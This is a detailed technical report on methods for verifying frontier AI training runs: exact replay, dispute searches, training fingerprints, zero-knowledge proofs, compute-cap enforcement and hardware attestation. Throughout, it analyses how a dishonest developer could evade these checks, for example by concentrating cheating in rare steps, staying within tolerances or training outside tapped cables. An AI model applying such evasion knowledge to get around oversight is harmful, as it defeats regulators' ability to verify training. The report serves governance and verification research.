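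Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different hardware. Reproducibility requires more than a fixed order of addition. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's do not by default. The built-in random-number generators also differ, so the same seed produces different numbers.

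If a re-run matches the record exactly, the verifier no longer needs a tolerance that a cheat could exploit. It also needs much less data, because it can compare 32-byte hashes instead of checkpoints that may run to terabytes. Hashes can't be used to compare results that agree only approximately.

Srivastava and colleagues get exact agreement between different GPUs by calculating with more digits than the final model needs and rounding after each layer. If they rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.3001 on one chip and 2.2999 on another would both become 2. But 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3, and the two runs would diverge from there. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near the halfway mark, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The auditor ignores the logged direction for values already close to a whole number, because following it could create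 a disagreement. If the developer's chip got 2.0001 and rounded down to 2, an auditor's chip that got 1.9999 and also rounded down would get 1.

This method produced identical weights on all three GPU types for a 23-million-parameter image classifier and for fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model's weights as proof-of-learning would. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged rounding decisions in a typical step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

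But the log grows with the amount of training data. Each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens, so at the same rate, a log for Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens would be more than 500 petabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2. The logs would have to be far smaller before anyone could use the method for pre-training at that scale.

### Finding the disputed step

Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for optimistic verification, in which the client accepts a result unless someone challenges it. For example, a company that paid a provider to train a model might notice odd behaviour and ask an auditor to repeat the training. The provider and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, then compare the roots. If the roots match, the provider did the declared training.

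If they differ, a binary search finds where the runs first diverged. The two sides compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If those match, the first difference lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. They keep halving the remaining stretch until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints of which only the first matches. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge with modest hardware can then re-run the stretch between those two checkpoints and decide who is wrong. A provider that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

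*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute much further. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and acts as referee if their results differ. Each provider submits, say, 20 checkpoint hashes. The providers then re-run only the first segment on which they disagree, with 20 finer checkpoints inside it, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. This takes 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the original computation, or a little over 5 percent. With 100 checkpoints at each level, it takes only about 1 percent, but storage for a model with 8 billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

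A training step is a long list of operations, mostly matrix multiplications. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee looks for the first one where the inputs match but the outputs differ. The referee then computes that operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources of a full step. The client is certain to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but may accept a false one if all of them are dishonest.

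Both schemes need a second party to carry out the whole training run, and a regulator overseeing a frontier developer will rarely have such a party. The search could still be useful after a random check fails. If the developer blamed the regulator's equipment or software, the two sides could use the search to narrow their disagreement to one multiplication, which a neutral laboratory could repeat.

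### What determinism costs

Developers already use deterministic software in production. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes the overhead in its training as minimal, and Thinking Machines, an American one, reports about 5 percent. The research systems have higher overhead, especially if results must match on different kinds of hardware.

| System | Where results match exactly | Largest model for the reported cost | Cost |
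|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | three types of NVIDIA GPU | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time; 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | different GPU types | 1 billion | about 60 percent more time |
| Xia and colleagues | same type of chip and same software | 7 billion, fine-tuning only | 13 to 50 percent more time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 1.6 billion, full pre-training | about 5 times the cost of optimised training |

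Much of the range in Xia and colleagues' figures comes from differences in text length. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, deterministic calculation made each step take 17 percent longer with texts of 512 tokens and 77 percent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens.

The Open-1B run of Donaghy and colleagues is the fullest demonstration so far. Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralised machine learning, trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s over about a month. It hashed the model's state after each of the 80,957 steps and published all the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The order of the data does not depend on the number of chips, so one consumer GPU or Apple computer can repeat a step that the whole cluster ran. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds and would take a single H100 roughly 20 minutes. No single auditor is likely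 to repeat the entire run, but many volunteers could cover it between them, which would catch small amounts of data that sampling can miss.

Making the run reproducible made training very inefficient. The chips achieved about 5 percent of their peak speed, compared with 27 percent for ordinary optimised software on the same cluster. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that. The team also used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work to save time, which somewhat reduced the model's quality. The whole run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

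Few commercial developers would accept a fivefold cost, given that Shavit expected even 20 percent to reduce compliance. The lower figures for deterministic software are more realistic for regulation, but that method works only if the verifier has the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

### A fingerprint for every step

Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each training step, so a developer doesn't have to choose between storing every state and leaving long stretches unchecked. The program makes each fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it, and hashing the result. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard for a developer to insert an undeclared update between steps.

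Some changes to the weights would not alter the compressed version. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must almost certainly affect more than a few weights, so spot checks of individual weights have a good chance of finding it. They also tried to train a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently while keeping its fingerprint, but the system still detected every meaningful change in the model's output.

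Fingerprints show that the weights are continuous from step to step, but not that each update was made as declared. To check this, the system re-runs about 1 percent of steps. It chooses them by a calculation on the record so far, including the result of the step in question, so the developer must commit to each result before learning whether the system will check it.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two H100s, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. When undeclared additions to the data reached the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected them almost every time, while Choi and colleagues' memorisation test often missed them. But the additions in this experiment were spread evenly through the run, and a developer that packed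 its extra data into one or two steps would have a much better chance of avoiding detection.

The verifier needs very little hardware, because the re-running happens on the developer's own machine and the verifier only checks the resulting certificate, which a single processor core can do. A small program runs alongside the training, performs the checks and signs the record. The scheme relies on the strong assumption that the developer cannot extract this program's keys or alter its code. Liu and Sharma disguise the code to prevent this, but a developer who succeeded anyway could sign any record. They mention a zero-knowledge proof of the checking program as a more secure but slower alternative. The disguised program may be adequate for their main purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government would have good reason to want something stronger against a well-funded developer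 with complete control of the machine.

### Choosing where to look

Xia and colleagues ask whether an auditor can do better than choosing steps uniformly at random. They study outsourced fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The provider records the loss and the size of the weight update at each step, then seals the record with hashes. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures look and draws about 80 percent of its sample from the most unusual 15 percent of steps. It draws the rest from the remaining steps, since a dishonest provider can report figures that look normal.

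In one trial, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor picked ten steps to check and accepted seven before finding the false update size. The provider had reported zero, but the re-run gave about 0.085. By then the auditor had re-run 34 steps, including those needed to get from a saved checkpoint to a selected step. This took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training.

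Whether the ranking saves work depends on the type of cheating. In longer runs with the same model, the most unusual 15 percent of steps contained 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Xia and colleagues then worked out how many checks would give a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step in 100-step runs of a smaller model:

| Planted violation | Checks with uniform sampling | Checks with ranking | Change in audit time |
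|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong learning rate in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Wrong learning rate in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

They calculated these numbers knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. An auditor who does not know what kind of cheating to expect cannot tell in advance whether ranking will help, so uniform sampling is the safer basis for a stated guarantee.

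Exact replay worked on fairly large models, which may be the more useful result for regulation. Xia and colleagues re-ran 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1 percent to the time per step. However, the auditor has to see the data and weights, and a successful audit is evidence only for the parts of training the auditor re-ran.

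### Committees, tolerances and penalties

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for slight differences in results between chips and tries to measure how large an honest difference can be. Before the job starts, someone briefly runs the declared training on ten types of NVIDIA and AMD GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The tolerance is these differences multiplied by a safety factor of three. After the provider has committed to its checkpoints, the protocol selects random intervals, and each committee member re-runs them. The committee compares gradients at the end of each interval and decides by majority vote.

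They compare gradients because later operations in a training step, such as clipping, can shrink the traces of tampering before they reach the weights. They also look at the whole distribution of differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large change in a few places.

This approach lets the provider save checkpoints far less often. In a test on a model with 4 billion parameters, saving one every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996, while the checks added 14.3 percent to the total computation. None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one in which the attacker knew the tolerance and tried to change the model's behaviour while staying within it. The same attack got past both proof-of-learning and the checks of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting each.

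These results are experimental, and the guarantee is narrower than one based on exact replay. It covers only deviations large enough to show in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state. The guarantee also requires most of the committee to be honest.

Honest providers can also fail checks. When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance under different conditions, the checks wrongly rejected 0.055 percent of honest intervals on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case. At the average rate, an honest provider facing 459 checks would have a 22 percent chance of failing at least one if the errors were independent. A regulator would want to repeat a failed check on other machines before accusing anyone.

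The system relies on a financial penalty to deter cheating that sampling might miss. The provider pays a deposit and loses some of it if it fails. Su and colleagues show that honesty pays when the penalty L satisfies

L > [S + (1 − p)V] ÷ (p − e) − R

where S is the training cost that cheating saves, V is the value of getting away with it, p is the chance of detection, e is the chance that an honest provider fails, and R is the payment for the job.

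A regulator pays the developer nothing, so R is zero, and adding forbidden data saves the developer no training cost, so S is at most zero. Suppose the forbidden training is worth $1 billion to the developer, the regulator re-runs 459 steps, and e is 0.5 percent, the figure Su and colleagues use. If 1 percent of the steps are false, p is 99 percent and a penalty of about $10 million is enough to deter it. If only 0.01 percent are false, p drops to 4.5 percent and the penalty has to be about $24 billion. Once p falls to e, no penalty is large enough.

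## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires an outsider to handle the training data and the weights. A developer may refuse this to protect its trade secrets, and a government may refuse it if the inspector works for a rival state. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer produces the proof on its own machines and hands it over as a short file. The verifier can use the file to check that training matched the committed record without seeing the data, the weights or, in the newest design, the model's architecture. Several states can check the same file, so they don't have to agree on an inspector.

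Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "zero-knowledge" merely because it is short. A short proof may still leak information, so a regulator that has promised confidentiality would have to check that the proof hides the inputs.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Published systems have proved the training of small models and single fine-tuning steps of larger ones. A blueprint from June 2026 describes how a developer could prove the pre-training of a frontier model, but nobody has built the complete system.

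### How to prove a computation

The developer first writes the computation as a list of equations, called constraints. For example, "multiply 3 by 4 and add 5" becomes a × b = c and c + d = e. The numbers that satisfy the equations are called the witness, which includes the weights, the data and every intermediate result. The developer commits to the witness and then must show that it satisfies all the equations.

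A random test can check many equations at once. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 16,384 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 800 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use a related test, called sumcheck, on committed matrices that the verifier never sees. Some functions are awkward to write as equations, so for these the developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

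These tests rely on exact arithmetic, so proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at twelve. Because nothing is rounded, numbers can be added in any order with the same result.

Training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because the witness also includes the gradients and the updated weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, by Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

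### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built a protocol for proving the full claim of origin for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they called this a first step and said that supporting larger models and reducing the cryptographic overhead remained to be done.

Two later systems proved the training of neural networks that classify images. zkDL, published by Sun and Zhang in 2023, handled models with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen followed in 2024. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small network by current standards. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

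VeriLoRA (Liao et al., 2026) was the first system to prove a fine-tuning step for large language models, including the backward pass and the weight update. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one step took about 250 seconds on a single A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. VeriLoRA is faster than Kaizen, even on a much larger model, partly because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer commits to them once, which takes between 3 and 9 minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and reuses the commitment at every step. Full pre-training changes all the weights at each step, so the developer cannot reuse a commitment this way.

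In Xia and colleagues' own tests of VeriLoRA, proofs took much longer to generate for longer texts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a proof took 45 seconds with 64 tokens and 327 seconds with 2,048. Checking the 2,048-token proof took another 47 seconds.

Even these times are far too long for pre-training. At 327 seconds per 2,048 tokens, a proof covering the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 690 million GPU-hours. That is 22 times the GPU-hours Meta used to train the model, although the 327-second figure is for a model with 3 percent as many parameters and covers only LoRA updates.

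Liao and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly a thousandfold over ordinary fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report about 11,000-fold for a model with 7 billion parameters, but this is probably too high, because it implies that an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds. An A100 at its peak speed of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s would need about 0.09 seconds for the forward pass alone. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but does not give the model's size.

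Faulty software can also undermine a sound protocol. Xia and colleagues tested a rewritten public version of zkLLM, a related system for proving the outputs of finished models, and found that proofs still passed after someone changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

### Why fixed-point arithmetic proves a different computation

AI chips train in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent grow as the numbers get larger. The systems above convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every value is a whole multiple of the same small unit.

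Floating-point and fixed-point arithmetic can give different answers to the same sum. In BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so a chip that adds 0.003 to 1 and stores the answer in BF16 gets 1. In fixed-point arithmetic with a unit of 1/65,536, the answer is about 1.003.

One such difference is tiny, but over many training steps the two calculations drift apart. A fixed-point proof can then be valid for weights that the developer's chips never produced. The verifier would have to accept the released weights because they are close to the proven ones, and a dishonest developer could hide changes within that tolerance.

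One solution is to run the model in the same arithmetic as the proof. *Sable* (2026), a paper on proving the outputs of language models, requires the proof to use a precisely defined function on whole numbers and the server to run that same function. Xia and colleagues say it is an open question whether formats that suit proofs are accurate enough for training. No frontier developer currently pre-trains entirely in 8-bit whole numbers, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, although the industry is moving towards lower precision.

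Their blueprint keeps the chip's arithmetic and writes its rounding rules into the constraints. It represents each floating-point number as three whole numbers, one each for the sign, the exponent and the digits. The constraints check that these parts combine and round as they do on the chip. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total takes an estimated 90 constraints.

This makes the proof match the chip's arithmetic but rules out the fast matrix test. Floating-point results depend on the order of addition, so A(Br) and Cr can differ even when C is correct, and the verifier has to check entries of C one by one. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, fully checking one matrix product would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints for 2,048 tokens. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, one GPU would need more than a year and a half for this. They therefore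 check only a random sample of the entries.

### The blueprint for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues posted the blueprint on 3 June 2026. It covers dense models, which use all their weights on every token, and deals only with pre-training. The procedure works like this:

1. The developer writes a **training specification**, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the size and type of every operation, the rounding rules, the order of addition, the communication between chips and the seed for shuffling the data. The developer publishes one hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
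2. The auditor chooses a secret random seed, which will later determine what to check, and publishes a commitment to it.
3. At each training step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer. The developer adds these to a hash-linked public record.
4. A device on the cables between servers hashes the traffic and adds its own values to the record.
5. The auditor signs the last entry, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed.
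6. The developer reloads the saved weights, re-runs the selected calculations on its own GPUs and produces a proof for the selected entries.

Earlier zero-knowledge systems exposed the architecture because the public checking program was built around it. This system instead uses a general program that reads the specification as a secret input. The proof shows that the specification matches the published hash, and the auditor learns only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

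The checking program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly while keeping some of its inputs secret. The developer's GPUs supply the intermediate results of training, called hints, and the program checks that each hint belongs to a committed Merkle root and follows from the other hints. These checks take much less computation than repeating the whole training step inside the virtual machine.

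The network device guards against a different kind of fraud, in which a developer invents a consistent record of a training run that never took place. Without the device, this would be possible because the developer writes every commitment itself. The proof therefore checks that a selected number appears both in the developer's record and at the right place in the observed traffic. The stronger version uses a passive tap that the auditor installs. The weaker one uses a network card with attested software and is easier to deploy in existing clusters.

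The auditor therefore has to trust the tap as well as the mathematics. The security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the tap and that whoever controls it is not working with the developer. The tap also misses traffic between chips inside the same server.

The developer has to save the weights at every step because the auditor may select any of them. Keeping the weights of the whole run is as impractical here as in replay, but 100 steps of Llama 3.1 405B take up a manageable 81 terabytes. A developer can therefore divide the run into short stretches and answer the auditor's questions about each stretch before deleting its weights. If the developer cannot produce the material for a selected step, the auditor rejects the run, because choosing another step would let the developer hide incriminating steps by claiming to have lost the material.

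### Three types of proof

The **genesis proof** tests whether the specification describes the software that the developer actually runs. The auditor picks items from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one complete training step on them from the starting weights. Because the auditor picks the items at random, the developer cannot prepare the answer in advance. The proof shows that the items belong to the dataset and that this first step followed the specification, but it does not cover later steps.

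An **in-training step proof** covers a selected part of a later step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using many cheap checks and a few expensive ones. Their example is for a run of 100,000 steps at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one proof | Number of proofs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
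| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| One whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.33 percent of an assumed $100 million training budget. However, the estimate for a whole step is based on a batch of 2,048 tokens, while most steps of Llama 3.1 405B used 16 million. Each entry in a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving a 16-million-token step could cost much more.

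An **ex-ante attestation** commits the developer to a rule before training starts and checks compliance during the run. The rule might be a limit on total compute, a ban on reinforcement learning, or a cap on the share of training data that a public classifier flags as dangerous. For the cap, the proof runs the classifier on a random sample of the committed data, which gives a good estimate of the overall share but would probably miss a single forbidden document.

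### What 4,605 random entries can detect

The sampling formula for replay also applies to the entries of a single large matrix. In the blueprint, the auditor checks 4,605 entries at random. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

The chance of a miss rises quickly when fewer entries are wrong. With the same sample, it is about 1 percent if one entry in a thousand is wrong and 63 percent if one in ten thousand is. A weight matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has 268 million entries, so a developer could change 27,000 of them and still be more likely than not to escape this check. To bring the chance back to 10⁻²⁰ when 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, the auditor would need 46,052 samples, which would take ten times as much computation.

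Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the other parts of the scheme help, because an error that affects later layers changes their committed values too. But the later layers may have processed the altered numbers correctly, leaving the altered entries as the only false ones. The researchers list finding the smallest change that would be useful to a cheat as an open problem.

The outputs of the attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, get a weaker check because each entry takes much more work to verify. The blueprint samples only 500 entries, so the chance of missing a 1 percent deviation is about 0.7 percent instead of 10⁻²⁰.

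All of these figures hold only if the auditor has chosen the right step and matrix. If 1 percent of the steps in a run are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps will almost certainly select at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. But as in replay, a developer can put all its cheating into one of 1.2 million steps, which the auditor will select less than 0.1 percent of the time. A better proof of each selected step cannot remove this weakness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call the result "detection-grade" verification. They mention a future version that would prove every step, but have not worked out its details or cost.

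### Enforcing a compute cap

To enforce a cap, the proof keeps a running total of FLOP. After each step t, the checking program calculates

F(t) = F(t − 1) + the FLOP of step t

and requires F(t) to be no higher than the published cap. It works out the FLOP of a step from the secret specification, so the developer does not have to reveal the size of the model.

Take a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 million tokens in every step. By the usual formula, each step costs

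6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can train for about 257,000 steps, or 4.1 trillion tokens. The next step would exceed the cap, so the developer could not produce a valid proof for it. A regulator could therefore learn of the problem during the run.

Adding up the total costs almost nothing, but the total is only as accurate as the record. At $14,000 per step, proving that each of 1.2 million steps did what the specification declared would cost about $17 billion. The auditor therefore has to rely on sampling to show that the steps were no larger than declared. The blueprint describes how it could detect four ways of hiding compute:

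- If the model's layers are wider than declared, the committed weights do not have the right dimensions, and opening one of them exposes the difference.
- If the model has more layers than declared, the gradients and the network traffic do not match the specification.
- If the developer trains on extra data, some batches contain items that are not in the committed dataset.
- If the developer runs extra steps, the tap records more rounds of communication than the public record contains.

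If a developer used more data than it declared, the chance of detecting this is 1 − α⁻Q, where α is the ratio of data used to data declared and Q is the number of random checks. Seven checks give a 99 percent chance of catching a developer that used twice as much data as it declared. For a developer that used 10 percent more, the same chance requires 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compute check would cost $15,000 to $25,000, much less than checking every detail of the procedure.

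These methods work only for training that sends data through the tapped cables, so they miss training inside a single server or in another building. A server with eight H100s running at Meta's reported utilisation could carry out about 10²³ FLOP in a year. That is only about 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap, but it would reach the proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training.

The counter also has to follow the rule's own definition of training compute, for example on whether to include the writing of synthetic data.

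### How reliable is the cost estimate?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. These figures are based partly on measurements of individual components and partly on projections, since nobody has measured the complete system.

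| Component | Added to the training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making calculations exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5 to 1.5% | Projected for optimised software; the version they tested added 1.6 to 3.3% |
| Storing the weights | less than 0.1% | Calculated |
| Producing the proofs | about 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |

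The first row may seem too low, because the same paper gives an overhead of 23 to 82 percent for the deterministic version of one operation, the backward pass through attention. The figures are compatible if that operation takes up only a small part of each step. Deterministic matrix multiplication accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the total, which leaves 0.8 to 7.4 points for attention. If the lowest and highest figures in the two ranges belong together, attention's backward pass took up

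0.8 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.5% of the time for short texts, and 7.4 ÷ 82 ≈ 9% for long ones.

These shares are plausible for a model of that size with texts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. At the same text length, attention would take a smaller share of the time in a wider model. Longer texts would increase the overhead.

A more serious omission is that the measured run did not use tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication, although large training runs commonly do. In the team's tests, making the communication between chips repeatable reduced its speed by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the better of the settings tested could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step, but suggest that chips could avoid most of this delay by calculating while they communicate. Without that overlap, the total added time would be about 8 to 20 percent. The blueprint proposes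 special communication software to avoid the slowdown, but the team has not yet built it.

The proving costs are even less certain. They are based on each GPU processing a million constraints per second, which the team says may be optimistic. They also rely on an estimate of 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

A 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, as cited in the blueprint, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The blueprint's estimate is lower, and affordable, mainly because the developer proves only a few complete training steps and small parts of others. The proofs themselves are still extremely slow. By the blueprint's own figures, a sampled proof for 2,048 tokens takes about 7,200 GPU-hours, while an H100 at Meta's reported utilisation could train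 on those tokens in about 12 seconds. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the blueprint does not show that a developer could affordably prove a whole run.

### What the blueprint does not cover

The blueprint does not yet cover mixture-of-experts architectures, reinforcement learning or training spread across several data centres. Many current frontier models use at least one of these.

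In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network selects which weights to use for each token. The specification cannot list these choices in advance, so the developer would have to commit to them during the run and prove that the network made them. In reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts, so that the proof could show that the model produced those attempts. If another model grades the attempts, that model needs its own chain of proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, which a fixed rule can grade.

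Some connections between the parts are missing too. The tap sees packets of data, while the developer commits to matrices. No stable public standard specifies which bytes in the traffic correspond to which numbers, and NVIDIA's communication software can change the layout between configurations. The blueprint also calls for a tap with an open, formally verified design that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Commercial taps exist, but no tap meets this specification.

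Faulty chips also make training harder to verify. Large clusters suffer an undetected calculation error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run as long as that of Llama 3.1 405B might contain between 300 and 3,000 errors. Any of these could make an honest developer fail a check, and a dishonest developer could try to blame them for deliberate changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have no reliable way to tell chip errors from deliberate changes.

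### The missing proof of backpropagation

The highest-risk problem is proving backpropagation, the backward pass that calculates the gradients, exactly as a GPU performs it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ask for a working proof for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with at least a million parameters, in which every gradient matches the GPU's result to the last bit. Llama 3.1 405B is about 400,000 times larger than that minimum. If such a proof is impossible, they say, the protocol will need a new design.

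The blueprint states at one point that nobody has proved backpropagation for a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this conflicts with its own description of zkDL, which proved the training of networks with tens of millions of parameters. Exactly matching floating-point arithmetic remains unsolved, since zkDL, Kaizen and VeriLoRA all use approximations that suit the proof system. The blueprint reuses operations from the forward pass and explains how they would cover the backward pass, but its developers have not run the two together at scale.

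The problem still appears to be open as of December 2026. Liang and colleagues wrote in October that proving every backward pass of a large language model was impractical with current techniques, and designed their own system to avoid it. In November, Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems, all of which first converted the models to whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic. Xia and colleagues also list the blueprint under what seems to be a new title, "Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training". This title is more cautious than the original claim that such verification "is possible".

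One of the blueprint's authors has since received a grant to look for cheaper protocols, starting with limits on pre-training compute. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), requests about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months. It says the project would most likely fail by finding only secure protocols that are too expensive or affordable ones that a cheat could defeat. The project would then try to map the trade-off between cost and security, and perhaps prove that some combinations are impossible.

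## Hardware attestation, outside sensors and undeclared training

Even a perfect proof of one training run leaves open what the developer's other chips were doing, and the developer writes the records behind it. To detect undeclared training, a verifier needs independent evidence about every chip that could take part in a large run. Researchers have proposed five main sources:

| Source of evidence | What it observes | What the verifier must trust |
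|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Which program ran on a chip, and its output | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to its owner |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | All data and instructions entering or leaving a chip | The makers of an added processor and its sealed enclosure |
| Weight snapshots | Parts of a model in a chip's memory at random moments | The chip's firmware and a complete list of chips |
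| Network tap | Traffic between servers | Whoever builds and installs the tap |
| Power or current sensor | Electricity use | Whoever installs the sensor, and any reference recording |

### Trusted execution environments

The trusted execution environment on NVIDIA's H100 is the most relevant existing one because it protects the AI chip itself, not just the server's main processor. According to Ansari, NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It can then issue a signed report on its state, which a trusted execution environment on the main processor verifies.

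In principle, a developer could use such reports to show that a run stayed below a compute limit or did not use a prohibited dataset.

Scale is the main obstacle, because frontier training uses thousands of GPUs. Ansari wrote in April 2026, relying on a 2025 report, that the H100's protection did not yet extend to work shared among several GPUs, though NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would support this. Until the protection covers whole clusters, Ansari considers it better suited to limited tasks on one chip.

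The other obstacle is physical security, since manufacturers designed these features for cloud computing and not to protect a chip from its owner. Ansari expects companies avoiding a reporting rule to look mostly for flaws in software and firmware, which existing protections can address. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack some chips physically. States could take chips apart in specialist laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, so Ansari worries more about someone adding a backdoor during manufacture. The proposed standard is that tampering should cost companies more than compliance, and that tampering by a state should leave traces an inspector can find.

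### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes hardware built for this purpose, called FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second "guarantee" processor, which could read, encrypt and sign everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

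The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts for the chips' computation. If three chips contribute 3 × 10²⁰, 4 × 10²⁰ and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to an intermediate result, the processors combine their receipts into one for 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which goes with the result to the next chip. By the end of training, the receipts form a record going back to the random starting weights, and the system can add up the compute without counting anything twice. The verifier might learn only that the total was below 10²⁵ FLOP.

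Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data. But computation done elsewhere might go uncounted if it enters the chip as data, as happens in distillation. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem that researchers can probably solve.

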